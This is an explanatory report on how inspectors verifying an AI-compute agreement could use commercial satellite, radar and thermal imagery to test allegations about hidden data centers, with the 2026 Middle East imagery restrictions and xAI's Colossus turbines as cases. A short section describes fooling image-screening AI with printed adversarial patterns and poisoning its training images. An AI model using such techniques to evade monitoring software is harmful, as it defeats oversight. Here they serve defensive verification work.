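The order is independent of the accuser if the accuser supplies only the location. The inspector chooses the supplier, the dates and the outline of the area, and receives the file directly. A reseller recommended by the accuser might deliver another forgery, and if the accuser knew the date, an accomplice could park a row of containers beside the warehouse that morning.

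The accused country shouldn't learn of the order either, but the reseller and the operator both need the coordinates, and a carelessly chosen name could reveal the order's purpose. Vantor also adds newly tasked images to its public catalog by default. If the country checked the catalog, it could notice that someone had recently paid for an image of an otherwise uninteresting field and clear the site before the inspector ordered a second one. Vantor sells private tasking, which keeps the image available only to the customer, but the customer has to arrange it beforehand.

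Ordering a wider area, with the site away from its center, makes it harder to tell from the order which building is suspected. This works well in an industrial district, where one order might include dozens of large buildings, but not in a desert where the suspected hall is the only building for miles. SkyWatch allows up to 150 square kilometers at 30 centimeters, which would cost $4,350 at its starting price, and Vantor allows up to 1,000 square kilometers.

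In the desert, dummy sites are better. The inspector could order images of the suspected hall and four other isolated buildings for $3,625, and someone who saw all five orders would have a one-in-five chance of guessing which building was the suspect. The dummies have to be sites that could plausibly interest an AI inspector, so cattle farms would not work. Planet Labs lets customers upload up to 400 targets at once, so an inspectorate could hide an urgent order among routine ones. Planet's *Q&A + Resources* (2025) lists a minimum price of $300 an image, so a round of 400 sites would cost at least $120,000.

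The fastest orders reveal the most, because Vantor's FastView and Planet Labs' reserved slots both require the customer to name a single point. A slow order can cover an irregular area and run alongside dummy orders, but there is more time for someone to leak it. If the dispute is about whether a large hall exists, the inspector can wait two weeks for a discreet order, since nobody can remove a hall in that time without leaving obvious traces. If it is about generators on trailers, or if the accusation is already in the newspapers, it makes more sense to pay for the next clear pass.

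### Hiding from predicted passes

Even if the order is secret, the host can predict when a satellite could photograph the site, because satellite orbits are public. The operators' ordering tools make this easy. UP42 lists possible Pléiades Neo passes over a chosen place for the next seven days. A sample response in Airbus' *Tasking*, a guide for customers who order directly, gives the start and end times of a future image to the thousandth of a second. A host could use such a list to move trucks and mobile generators indoors before each pass.

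This would be manageable with one satellite, but several companies can photograph the same site every day. Pléiades Neo can photograph any place at least twice a day, and Planet Labs' SkySat satellites can do so five to seven times. EOSDA's *High-resolution Imagery Price List* gives 15 times a day for BlackSky's newest satellites, which have a resolution of 35 centimeters. Vantor also advertises up to 15, which brings the total to as many as 39 opportunities a day. If they were evenly spread over 12 hours of daylight, one would come about every 18 minutes. In practice they bunch together, and the maximums don't apply everywhere, so there will be longer gaps. A host that wanted to use those gaps would still have to schedule activity in its yard around the satellites of several foreign companies.

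The host also can't tell from a satellite's orbit whether it will photograph the site. A satellite passing overhead records only the strip it points its camera at, and the European Space Agency says Pléiades Neo accepts new instructions as little as 15 minutes in advance. To be safe, the host would have to hide its equipment from every pass, which in effect means keeping it indoors all day.

The main parts of a large data center are too big to move between satellite passes. A hall covering 100,000 square meters can't be moved, and a substation is connected to high-voltage lines. Cooling equipment is nearly as hard to move. One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and disconnecting them would leave the computers without cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) names cooling equipment as a key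 reason that large data centers can be found. A single backup generator is easier to move, but a large site has rows of them, and removing them would leave empty concrete pads.

Hiding the large features takes planning before construction. Substations in China are often indoors, although the cables coming out remain visible. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and produce more heat. For now, a host that copied Amazon's design would have a better chance of deceiving an inspector than one that moved trucks around a yard.

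### What a new image can test

A new image shows the outside of the site at one moment, so its value depends on what the insider has alleged.

| Allegation | What a new optical image can show |
|---|---|
| A large hall stands at these coordinates | Whether it is there now |
| The hall has its own substation and cooling plant | Whether such equipment stands outdoors, and sometimes what type it is |
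| Twenty generators stood here last month | Whether they are there now, or whether empty pads remain |
| The company trained an AI model here last week | Nothing about what the computers were doing |

A new image gives the clearest result when it shows no building at the site. If the submitted picture shows a finished data center in October and a new image from December shows undisturbed grass at the same spot, the submitted picture is false or shows a different place, because demolition would have left rubble or bare ground.

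Finding the hall is less conclusive, because it confirms that the insider gave the location of a real building but not that the equipment in the picture ever existed. If a new image of the altered warehouse shows no generators, the forger may have invented them, or the host may have removed them after the date on the picture. Undisturbed grass where the generators supposedly stood would favor forgery, while fresh concrete pads would favor removal. If the new image shows the generators in place, it strongly supports that part of the allegation, although they could still be decoys.

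If the cooling equipment is visible, the inspector can also test a claim about the site's size. Epoch AI used the number and size of the fans on the seven Omaha towers to estimate that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat, which almost exactly matched a permit document. But the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice such an estimate, depending on how a company runs the equipment.

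Misidentifying the equipment can cause a worse error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They corrected the mistake after learning what the equipment was. Such a mistake would be harder for an inspector to catch at an undeclared site, where it could make a modest violation look alarming.

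## Suppliers that withhold, delay or alter imagery

An inspector who orders a new image no longer has to trust the insider about what stands at the site, but must trust the satellite operator that supplies the image. The operator can refuse the order, deliver the image after the site has changed, or deliver an altered image. Refusal and delay are much better documented than alteration, mainly because of the war in Iran. In 2026, Planet Labs and Vantor restricted images of a region that includes the Gulf states, where Khazna is building its Ajman data center.

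### The restrictions during the Iran war

Before the Iran war, Planet Labs usually released its sharpest images within hours of taking them. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on February 28, journalists used commercial satellite images to show damage at American bases and at a girls' school in Minab, where a strike killed about 175 people. The images suggested that the United States had hit the school, though the Pentagon at first disputed this. According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), news organizations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion as the images suggested.

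The companies then limited access in steps. The table is based mainly on what they told customers and reporters, as described in CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), Shakil (2026) for Reuters, and CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Company | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Planet Labs | A four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
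| About March 10 | Planet Labs | A 14-day delay, now also covering all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| March | Vantor | Controls over parts of the Middle East, which can limit who orders new images or buys old ones |
| April 4 | Planet Labs | No images taken since March 9, for an indefinite period, with exceptions case by case |

Vantor also slowed its release of free images of the Persian Gulf to news organizations, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026).

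In March, Planet Labs and Vantor said that no government had ordered their limits on Middle East imagery, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet Labs said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to attack allied forces and civilians. In April, it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images voluntarily. Vantor said it had received no explicit request and was following a policy it had held for years. Both accounts could be true if officials saw no need to ask a company that was already withholding images. Several smaller operators declined to comment or did not answer CJR's questions, so customers could not tell how many companies had complied.

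Critics doubted the official reason for April's indefinite delay. Sam Lair, who studies nuclear proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay was enough to prevent targeting and guessed that embarrassing images had prompted the longer one. His guess is unproven, but an inspector would face the same problem whatever the motive, because a restriction meant to protect an air base also covers any data center nearby.

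Open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that the restrictions removed independent checks during the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when the facts were most in dispute. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Iran had also cut off most internet access, so fewer photographs were coming from the ground.

Reporters at the *Washington Post* partly worked around the gap. They overlaid satellite images that Iran had published of damage at American bases on older Planet Labs images and coarser European ones. The comparison suggested that Iran's images were genuine, though Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that recent Planet Labs images would have given the team full confidence. The reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, including ten structures that Iran's images had not captured. An inspector could also test an accuser's imagery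 by comparing it with older or coarser images.

Planet Labs kept photographing the region and only blocked access to the files, according to *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), from the trade publication SatNews. In early July, the company restored access to about 250,000 images taken since March 9 (Кенер, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, 2026). The images eventually filled the gap of nearly four months, but a gap that long would cover 13 to 22 percent of the 18 to 30 months that a large data center usually takes to build. Even a 14-day delay could be too long in a dispute over generators that can be moved.

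The April rule also applied retroactively. Under the 14-day delay, customers should already have been able to get images from March 9 to about March 21, so Planet Labs apparently withdrew some images it had already released. An inspector should therefore download useful archived images at once, since they may not stay in the catalog.

### The position in December 2026

The July reopening did not end the restrictions. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported on November 30 that Planet Labs was limiting images of the Middle East, including Gaza and southern Lebanon, at the US government's request. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* opinion video that described similar limits over wide areas of the Gulf. Abdel-Ghani doesn't say when these limits began,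 so Planet Labs may have reimposed limits after July or lifted only some of them. The article includes a Planet Labs image of a Saudi airport taken on September 18, which suggests that the company was still releasing some images of the region in the fall.

The rules may soon become stricter. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The plan would focus on companies that regularly supply the government.

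### How governments limit operators

Since 1992, every American operator has needed a license from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather. The license lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security, a power called "shutter control". CJR reported in May 2026 that the government had never formally used this power. SatNews calls the 2026 restrictions shutter control, but Planet Labs described them as a voluntary response to a request.

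That difference would matter to an inspector who wanted to challenge a restriction. Since 2020, the rules have required formal limits to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. With an informal request, the inspector has no order to contest, and the company can set the boundaries itself.

A separate US law, passed in 1996, bars American operators from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign companies. Since 2020, the limit has been 40 centimeters. That rules out the sharpest images, which an inspector might want for counting cooling fans.

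A government can also buy a satellite's imaging time. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. Buying all such capacity worldwide would be much harder now because several companies operate high-resolution satellites, but governments still reserve capacity for ordinary reasons. Planet Labs announced in *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) that Germany would get exclusive use of some of its tasking capacity. An inspector should ask whether an operator's best satellites are already committed to the accused country or one of its allies.

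Persuasion is cheaper than either method. The US government is the largest customer of the companies that restricted their images, so they have a strong reason to comply with its requests. Ukraine announced in May 2024 that it, too, had signed an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory, because Russia might use them. A country accused of hiding a data center could seek a similar agreement and plausibly cite military security.

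An inspectorate that relied on free images from a friendly government could quickly lose them in a dispute with that government. In 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government had bought and shared.

### European, Asian and public satellites

When Planet Labs stopped releasing images, researchers bought high-resolution ones from the European company Airbus. They also found images from European, South American and Asian satellites through resellers such as UP42 in Berlin and SI Imaging Services in South Korea. Airbus would not tell CJR whether it had its own policy for the region, and said only that it complied with sanctions, export controls and other rules.

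Free data from the European Union's Copernicus Sentinel satellites was also valuable. Bellingcat used Sentinel-1 radar data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf, and Reuters used three types of Sentinel satellite to identify a suspected oil spill near Kharg Island.

Even this public source was open to American pressure. On May 26, US officials asked the European Union to delay Sentinel images, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images' release* (2026). The Council of the EU (2026) agreed on July 13 to withhold Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for part of the Gulf of Oman until 24 hours after collection. An annex to the decision lists the area's coordinates, although Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* (2026) said the exact boundary was unpublished.

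On July 29, the Council of the EU's one-sentence correction, *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), declared the decision's publication null and void. The correction doesn't cancel the delay, although some news reports took it to mean that the Council had withdrawn the decision.

In October, Williams reported in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (2026) that Bellingcat had found Sentinel images of those areas were also arriving a day late. The delays had begun in March, four months before the published decision. A week after Bellingcat's report, an EU spokesperson admitted to "restrictive measures" but would not confirm where they applied, according to Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). The spokesperson said such procedures stay secret unless the Council decides otherwise.

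A one-day delay makes no difference to a dispute over a finished hall. The episode matters to inspectors because a request from Washington affected a supplier that seemed independent of it, and because outsiders discovered part of the delay only by measuring it. An inspectorate could monitor suppliers the same way, by recording how long each image takes to appear and checking for regions where the wait suddenly grows.

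### American and Chinese operators

China is the obvious alternative to American suppliers. Kevin O'Connell, whom NEWSru.co.il identifies as the head of the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China can easily provide images of areas that American companies restrict. But the United States and China would probably be the most important members of an AI agreement, and each would have reason to distrust the other's satellite companies.

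The war deepened that distrust. According to The Space Review, the United States sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese companies, Earth Eye and Chang Guang, over satellite images that it said had helped Iran. In September, American officials said that Iran had obtained images from Chinese sources before a missile strike killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Beijing denied involvement, according to Ynetnews' *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026). Sanctions could also stop an inspectorate that uses American banks or staff from paying a Chinese operator.

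Chinese images could still be useful when China is the accused country, depending on what they show. A Chinese operator has little reason to invent a secret Chinese data center, so its image of one is strong evidence. If its image shows an empty field, that is weak evidence that nothing was built, because the government could have asked the company to erase the data center or supply an older picture. The same reasoning applies to Vantor and Planet Labs when the United States is accused.

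The best result would be matching images from an American operator and a Chinese one, ordered separately. If the images didn't match, the inspector would need a third supplier that neither government could easily pressure. South Korean and European companies are reasonable candidates, although China might object to them because South Korea and Europe have close ties to the United States.

### When two images are really one

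Buying from two suppliers helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose one in 50 delivered images is wrong in a way the inspector can't see. Two independent images would both be wrong in one case in 2,500. If two resellers deliver copies of the same scene, the chance that both are wrong is still one in 50, but the inspector may feel far more confident.

This mistake is easy to make because different resellers sell the same operators' images. *Update On Global Security Zones &amp; Data Delivery Options* appears on the website of Apollo Mapping, a reseller that offers images from Airbus, Vantor and Planet Labs. The inspector therefore can't use a different company name on the invoice to determine who took the picture.

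| What two images may share | How an inspector can find out |
|---|---|
| The scene | Compare the operator's scene identifier, capture time and viewing angle |
| The satellite | Compare satellite names, even when the capture dates differ |
| The processing | Ask who corrected each image, and order less processed files from the operators |
| The government | Check where each operator holds its license, not where the reseller has its office |

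The inspector should ask for the operator's own identifiers because a reseller may rename the files. The inspector should also convert capture times to the same time zone. A file stamped 07:04:12 Greenwich Mean Time and one stamped 11:04:12 Ajman time were captured in the same second.

If the records are missing, moving traffic can show that two pictures came from the same satellite capture. A truck driving at 90 kilometers an hour covers 25 meters in a second, or 50 pixels in a 50-centimeter image. If two pictures show every truck on a busy highway in exactly the same place, they almost certainly come from one capture, even if one is in color and the other in black and white. If Vantor's account is right, MizarVision's colored picture of Konarak was such a case.

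Planet Labs and Vantor have separate satellites, but both restricted imagery of the same region within days of each other. For an accusation against the United States, using images from both companies would guard well against a technical fault but offer little protection against government pressure.

### Tampering with images and with the software that reads them

An attacker could alter an image on the satellite, at the ground station, in the operator's processing system, at the reseller, or on the inspector's own computers. In April 2023, a team from the French company Thales demonstrated an attack on a satellite by taking control of OPS-SAT, a small experimental one that the European Space Agency had offered as a target for a security exercise. Thales said the attack could alter pictures from the satellite's camera and hide chosen areas in them. The team started with an ordinary user's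 access to the satellite's software, which an outsider would not normally have on a commercial satellite.

A commercial operator could secretly alter its images, but this is not a documented practice. It would also be risky, because a single image from a competitor could expose the change and ruin the operator's business. To hide a data hall, the operator would also have to remove the hall's shadow, access road and power lines, and do the same in every later image. Putting a new date on a genuine older image would be easier, though free images from the week of the false date might expose it.

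The wide orders and dummy sites that keep an order secret also make tampering harder, because the supplier doesn't know what to erase. A hash that the inspector makes on delivery can't reveal earlier tampering by the supplier. Ideally, the satellite operator would hash the data as soon as it reached the ground and send the hash to the inspector separately, so that the inspector could detect any change by a reseller.

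An inspectorate that watched thousands of sites would probably use AI to choose which images its analysts examine, and an attacker could target that software without altering the images. Andrew Du and colleagues demonstrated one method in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022). They placed printed patterns on or around cars and photographed the cars from above. The patterns made a detection program much less likely to find the cars, though a person would still have seen them in the pictures.

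Nobody appears to have shown that a painted roof can hide a data center from satellite software. An attacker might also corrupt the software's training images so that it learns to ignore a particular arrangement of cooling equipment, but this too is hypothetical for an AI inspectorate. Both attacks are most dangerous in routine monitoring, when nobody looks at the images the software doesn't flag. Once an insider has named a site, an analyst can examine it directly.

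### What nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the closest working model. It has its own imagery analysts and buys images from several commercial operators, so it does not depend on accusing countries to interpret the evidence. It accepts information from those countries but checks it against other sources.

In April 2008, the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) photographs and other information about a building at Dair Alzour, Syria, that Israel had bombed the previous September. American officials said the building had been a secret nuclear reactor. The agency studied satellite images and sent inspectors to the site in June, where they took samples that contained particles of processed uranium. In May 2011, it concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The satellite images helped the agency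 decide what to ask and where to look, but they were not enough on their own to settle the case.

An AI inspectorate could copy the in-house analysts and the range of suppliers. It should also sign contracts with operators in several countries before any dispute begins, and require each operator to say when a government has restricted an order. Otherwise, inspectors might blame bad weather for a missing image that was withheld for political reasons. Even an established agency needs this protection, since Abdel-Ghani lists monitoring of Iran's nuclear program among the work that the Iran restrictions impede.

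The agency also asked to visit three other places in Syria, and in November 2008 it reported that satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers there shortly after its request. An AI inspector should therefore order a new image before asking the host about a site, and another soon afterward.

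## Comparing optical, radar and thermal images

A new optical image from a reliable supplier can still mislead an inspector if someone has lined up empty containers to look like generators. Satellite radar responds mainly to shape, roughness and metal, and thermal cameras respond to heat, so a prop that looks right in one kind of image may look wrong in another.

### What each sensor records

A radar satellite sends pulses to one side and measures the delay and strength of their echoes. A smooth surface, such as a parking lot, reflects the pulses away from the satellite and looks dark. A wall and the ground in front of it form a corner that reflects the pulses straight back, so the side of a data hall that faces the satellite appears as a bright line. The flat roof behind it is often dark, with bright spots where equipment stands. The steel frames and transformers of an outdoor substation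 appear as a dense cluster of bright points, while generators and cooling units, which are mostly metal boxes, appear as rows of bright points.

Radar also gives an inspector a way to check height. The satellite places each object according to its distance, and the top of a wall is closer to the satellite than the base, so the top appears shifted toward the satellite. On the far side, the building casts a radar shadow where no pulses reach the ground. If the angle is measured from vertical, then on level ground:

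shift = height ÷ tan(angle)

shadow length = height × tan(angle)

At a radar incidence angle of 45 degrees, the roof of a 15-meter-high hall appears shifted by 15 meters, and the hall's shadow is also 15 meters long. At 35 degrees, the shift is about 21 meters and the shadow about 11. Radar shadows point away from the satellite regardless of the sun's position, so a supposed radar image is suspect if its shadows match those cast by the sun in the optical image.

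Software can estimate surface temperatures from a thermal image. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that heat from a data center's walls, roofs, chillers and substations could be visible from orbit, but has not tested this. Some equipment should look warmer than the rest. Gas turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hot. An air-cooled chiller blows out air clearly warmer than its surroundings, but a cooling tower sheds much of its heat by evaporating water, so its exhaust may be only slightly warm. Night is usually the best time for a thermal image, because the sun heats roofs and empty containers during the day.

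| Sensor | Resolution | What it could show at a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpest commercial optical satellites | 25 to 30 centimeters | Single generators and cooling units, and their larger fans |
| Sharpest commercial radar, from companies such as ICEYE and Umbra | 25 centimeters or finer | Single containers, transformers and steel frames, but no colors or markings |
| Sentinel-1 radar (free) | About 5 by 20 meters | The hall and a large substation |
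| HotSat-2 thermal (commercial) | 3.5 meters | Warm parts of a roof, banks of cooling units and well-spaced turbines |
| Landsat thermal (free) | 100 meters | Whether a very large site is warmer than the land around it |

A radar image is harder to read than an optical image of the same resolution. Echoes from within each pixel interfere with one another, making even a uniform surface look grainy. An analyst may see a row of bright marks but be unable to tell what they are.

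The announced footprint of the Ajman data center would fill about 8,200 pixels in a HotSat-2 thermal image but only 10 in a Landsat one. Suppose a turbine has a patch of hot metal 2 meters on a side, at 200 degrees Celsius, and the ground around it is at 20 degrees. If both radiate perfectly and the patch falls within one pixel, that pixel would appear to be at about 109 degrees in the HotSat-2 image. In the Landsat image, it would look less than 0.2 degrees warmer than the ground, which an analyst could not distinguish from ordinary variation in ground temperature. Free thermal images such as Landsat's are therefore of little use for telling whether a particular machine is running.

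### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Optical images can also help test how much power an insider says a site uses. Nearly all the electricity that computers consume turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment limits how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and used them to relate the capacity of a unit to its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Its formulas are:

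computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = computing power × peak PUE

"Computing power" here means the electricity the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power capacity divided by the capacity of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

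One of Google's Omaha buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. The model's estimate of their cooling capacity from the image is 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. The permit document lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat, so the listed capacity equals 211.7 megawatts, within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

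This match confirms the cooling capacity but not the power of the computers. The cooling overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE, so 210.5 megawatts of cooling would imply 175 to 210 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts for each building and doesn't explain the gap. Google may have installed spare towers or run them well below their rated capacity. Cooling equipment therefore seems to be a better guide to the most power a site could use than to how much it does use.

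The model's errors have been smaller than the factor of two that Epoch AI allows for. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so the model may be less accurate for a new site. Epoch AI also estimates that 80 percent of its computing power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

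Suppose an insider says a hidden site has 300 megawatts of computing equipment, and a new image shows two cooling towers like those in Omaha. Together, the towers could remove about 60 megawatts of heat, which implies about 55 megawatts of computing with a cooling overhead of 1.1.

| Basis for the range | Computing power |
|---|---|
| Within a factor of 1.4 | 39 to 77 megawatts |
| Within a factor of 2 | 27 to 109 megawatts |
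| Same ratio of computing to cooling as Epoch AI lists for Omaha | 23 megawatts |

An allegation of 300 megawatts would be far too high unless the site had cooling equipment that the image didn't show. An allegation of 100 megawatts would be doubtful but possible. The inspector couldn't use the image to choose between allegations of 30 and 60 megawatts. An insider may know the site's total power but not the share that goes to computers.

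An allegation about the number of chips is harder to test. Epoch AI lists 79 megawatts for each of the first three Omaha buildings, but estimates their computing capacity at the equivalent of 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100s. The third building opened later and probably has more efficient chips. An inspector who knew only a building's power could therefore misjudge its computing capacity by nearly a factor of three.

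The factor-of-two range assumes that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly, so it doesn't cover a mistake like the one at Microsoft's Fairwater site, where Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. An inspector who is unsure should run the calculation for each plausible type and report all the results. A thermal image might help tell the types apart, since dry equipment should blow out warmer air than an evaporative tower. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images for this purpose.

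Other evidence can narrow the estimate. For Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's data center in Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's power, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Its estimates for Colossus ranged more widely, from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the cooling model to a site in China, also uses company disclosures, and estimates 170 megawatts of computing power. Without permits or disclosures, an inspector at an undeclared site would have to rely on the substation and the insider for a second figure.

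### The turbines at Colossus

Cooling equipment shows what a site could do, but an inspector may also need to know whether the machines are running. That question arose in 2025 during a dispute over air pollution at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. Both sides could see the same equipment but disagreed about whether it was on. The decisive images came from airplanes rather than satellites.

xAI began installing gas turbines soon after the announcement of the project in June 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by a nonprofit that opposed the turbines, says that the group asked the county health department for the site's permits that August and learned that there were none. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines on January 3, 2025, according to Pallone (2026), a Democratic congressman who set out the history in a letter to Elon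 Musk.

The law center commissioned the March 31, 2025, flight that found 35 turbines, and it published the pictures on April 9. Together the turbines could generate 422 megawatts, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry*, nearly three times the 150 megawatts the local utility was supplying in May.

At the time of the flight, xAI apparently had no air permit for any of the 35 turbines. The Federation of American Scientists' guide says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and that the other 20 broke their terms. Bisnow also reports that 15 were permitted. The application date and the result of the records request contradict both accounts. The figure of 15 came from an application that the county had not yet approved.

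Officials and a lawyer for the law center also disagreed about whether xAI needed a permit. *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis* (Sainz, 2025) reports that officials cited an exemption for turbines that operate for up to 364 days. The lawyer replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway. The aerial photographs could establish how many turbines there were, but not whether xAI needed a permit for them.

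Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, accepted the count of 35 turbines but said that only 15 were on and that xAI was storing the others at the site, the Taipei Times reported. An ordinary photograph could not easily test that claim, because a turbine in storage can look the same as one in use.

The law center then arranged a second flight, on which a photographer imaged the site with a handheld thermal camera, according to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that the images showed heat coming from 33 of the 35 turbines. That is 18 more than the 15 that were supposedly on while the rest were in storage.

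Heat is strong evidence of recent use but doesn't prove that a machine is running when the image is taken. A large turbine stays warm for hours after it shuts down, and an image of its surface can't show how much electricity it is producing. The exact number in use during the flight is therefore somewhat uncertain, but the images still conflict with the mayor's explanation, since a turbine in storage should have been cold.

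xAI's public replies defended its legal position and gave no different count. In June 2025 the company said that its temporary units complied with all applicable laws. In July it told WREG, a Memphis television station, that it had decommissioned all of them and was running only turbines that its new permit allowed. The county had issued that permit on July 2. It covered 15 turbines with equipment to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions, according to the Tri-State Defender.

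Later images and documents support the claim that xAI had reduced the number of turbines. The NAACP's June statement, *Elon Musk’s xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025), says satellite images showed that the company had removed some smaller turbines but added three larger ones. In April 2026, the Shelby County Health Department's *PUBLIC NOTICE* (2026) announced a request to cut the number of permitted turbines from 15 to 12, the same number as in the satellite image from the previous October.

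Pallone's letter wrongly says that xAI added turbines between June 2025 and March 2026 until it had 35. The law center's images already showed 35 in March 2025.

The law center was not a neutral source, because it was xAI's main accuser and chose when to fly. Its count is still reliable because the mayor, who supported the project, agreed with it. No one on xAI's side confirmed the thermal finding, so an inspector would have wanted a separate thermal image. HotSat-2 did not launch until a year later. It might be able to repeat the test from orbit, but hot turbines standing close together could merge into one bright patch.

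The county's air pollution board dismissed the appeals over the turbines and the permit as moot in December 2025. By then, a similar dispute had begun across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had installed turbines to power its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes thermal drone footage the news organization took there. DroneXL (2026) reports that the footage showed at least 15 turbines running in late January, nearly two weeks after the Environmental Protection Agency had clarified that such turbines need permits.

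According to court documents that Pallone cites, at least 27 turbines were on the site by January 6. That figure counts turbines that had arrived, so it is compatible with the count of turbines that were visibly hot. By June there were at least 60. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal court rejected a request by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over the turbines.

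### How several sensors expose a decoy

Everyone agreed that the turbines at Colossus were real. When an object might be a decoy, an inspector has to check whether it is what it appears to be. Optical, radar and thermal sensors can each rule out some kinds of fake.

| What is at the site | Optical image | Radar image | Thermal image at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running data center | Hall and equipment | Strong echoes from metal equipment | Warm cooling equipment |
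| Shapes painted on the ground | Equipment without proper shadows | Flat ground | No sign of machinery |
| Wood or fabric models | Equipment with shadows | Weak or oddly shaped echoes | No sign of machinery |
| Empty steel containers | Equipment with shadows | Strong echoes, much like real equipment | No sign of machinery |
| Real data center, not running | Hall and equipment | Strong echoes from metal equipment | Little or no heat |

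Radar easily exposes the cheapest decoys. Paint has no height, so it produces neither a shift nor a radar shadow. Microwaves partly pass through dry wood and fabric, so a wood or fabric model of a generator returns a weaker echo than a steel box. But the decoy that would worry an inspector most is a row of real shipping containers, which are also steel boxes. Radar would confirm the undisputed fact that large metal objects stand beside the warehouse, but not whether they are generators.

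A thermal image is more useful against containers, as long as the inspector looks at the cooling equipment rather than the backup generators. Backup generators are off almost every day, so a cold row of them is normal, but cooling equipment at a busy data center runs day and night. If a site supposedly has 100 megawatts of computers running but its cooling units are no warmer than the parking lot on several nights, either the computers are off or the heat is leaving some other way.

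A host could fake the heat as well. A thermal camera measures how warm a surface is, not how much heat the site produces, and warming a surface takes little power. The 14 fan openings on the Omaha building have a combined area of about 333 square meters. Keeping that area 10 degrees warmer than the air in light wind would take roughly 50 to 70 kilowatts, less than 1/3,000 of the towers' cooling capacity. A few dozen electric heaters might fool someone who looked at a single thermal image. Fooling someone who had several weeks of images would be harder, because the host would have to imitate how the warmth of real cooling equipment changes with the weather and the computers' workload.

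The power connection is harder to fake. A data center with 100 megawatts of equipment needs high-voltage lines or its own power plant, and both are large enough to see. The size of a substation also gives a rough idea of how much power it can supply. At Colossus, the utility had said one new substation would provide 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a third substation looked about the same size, which suggested it could provide roughly as much, and the utility's later announcement supported this. If a supposed data center has no power line leading to it and no turbines of its own, it is much more likely to be a decoy.

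Colossus 2 shows the risk of relying too heavily on that test. SemiAnalysis, which tracks the AI industry, published a picture of the site that showed neither a substation nor turbines, yet the data center was real. According to Scientific American, its main power plant was across the state line in Southaven. An inspector who ordered only a small image centered on the hall might have mistaken the hall for an empty shell. The image should be wide enough to follow power lines away from the building, and the inspector should consider that cables may run underground.

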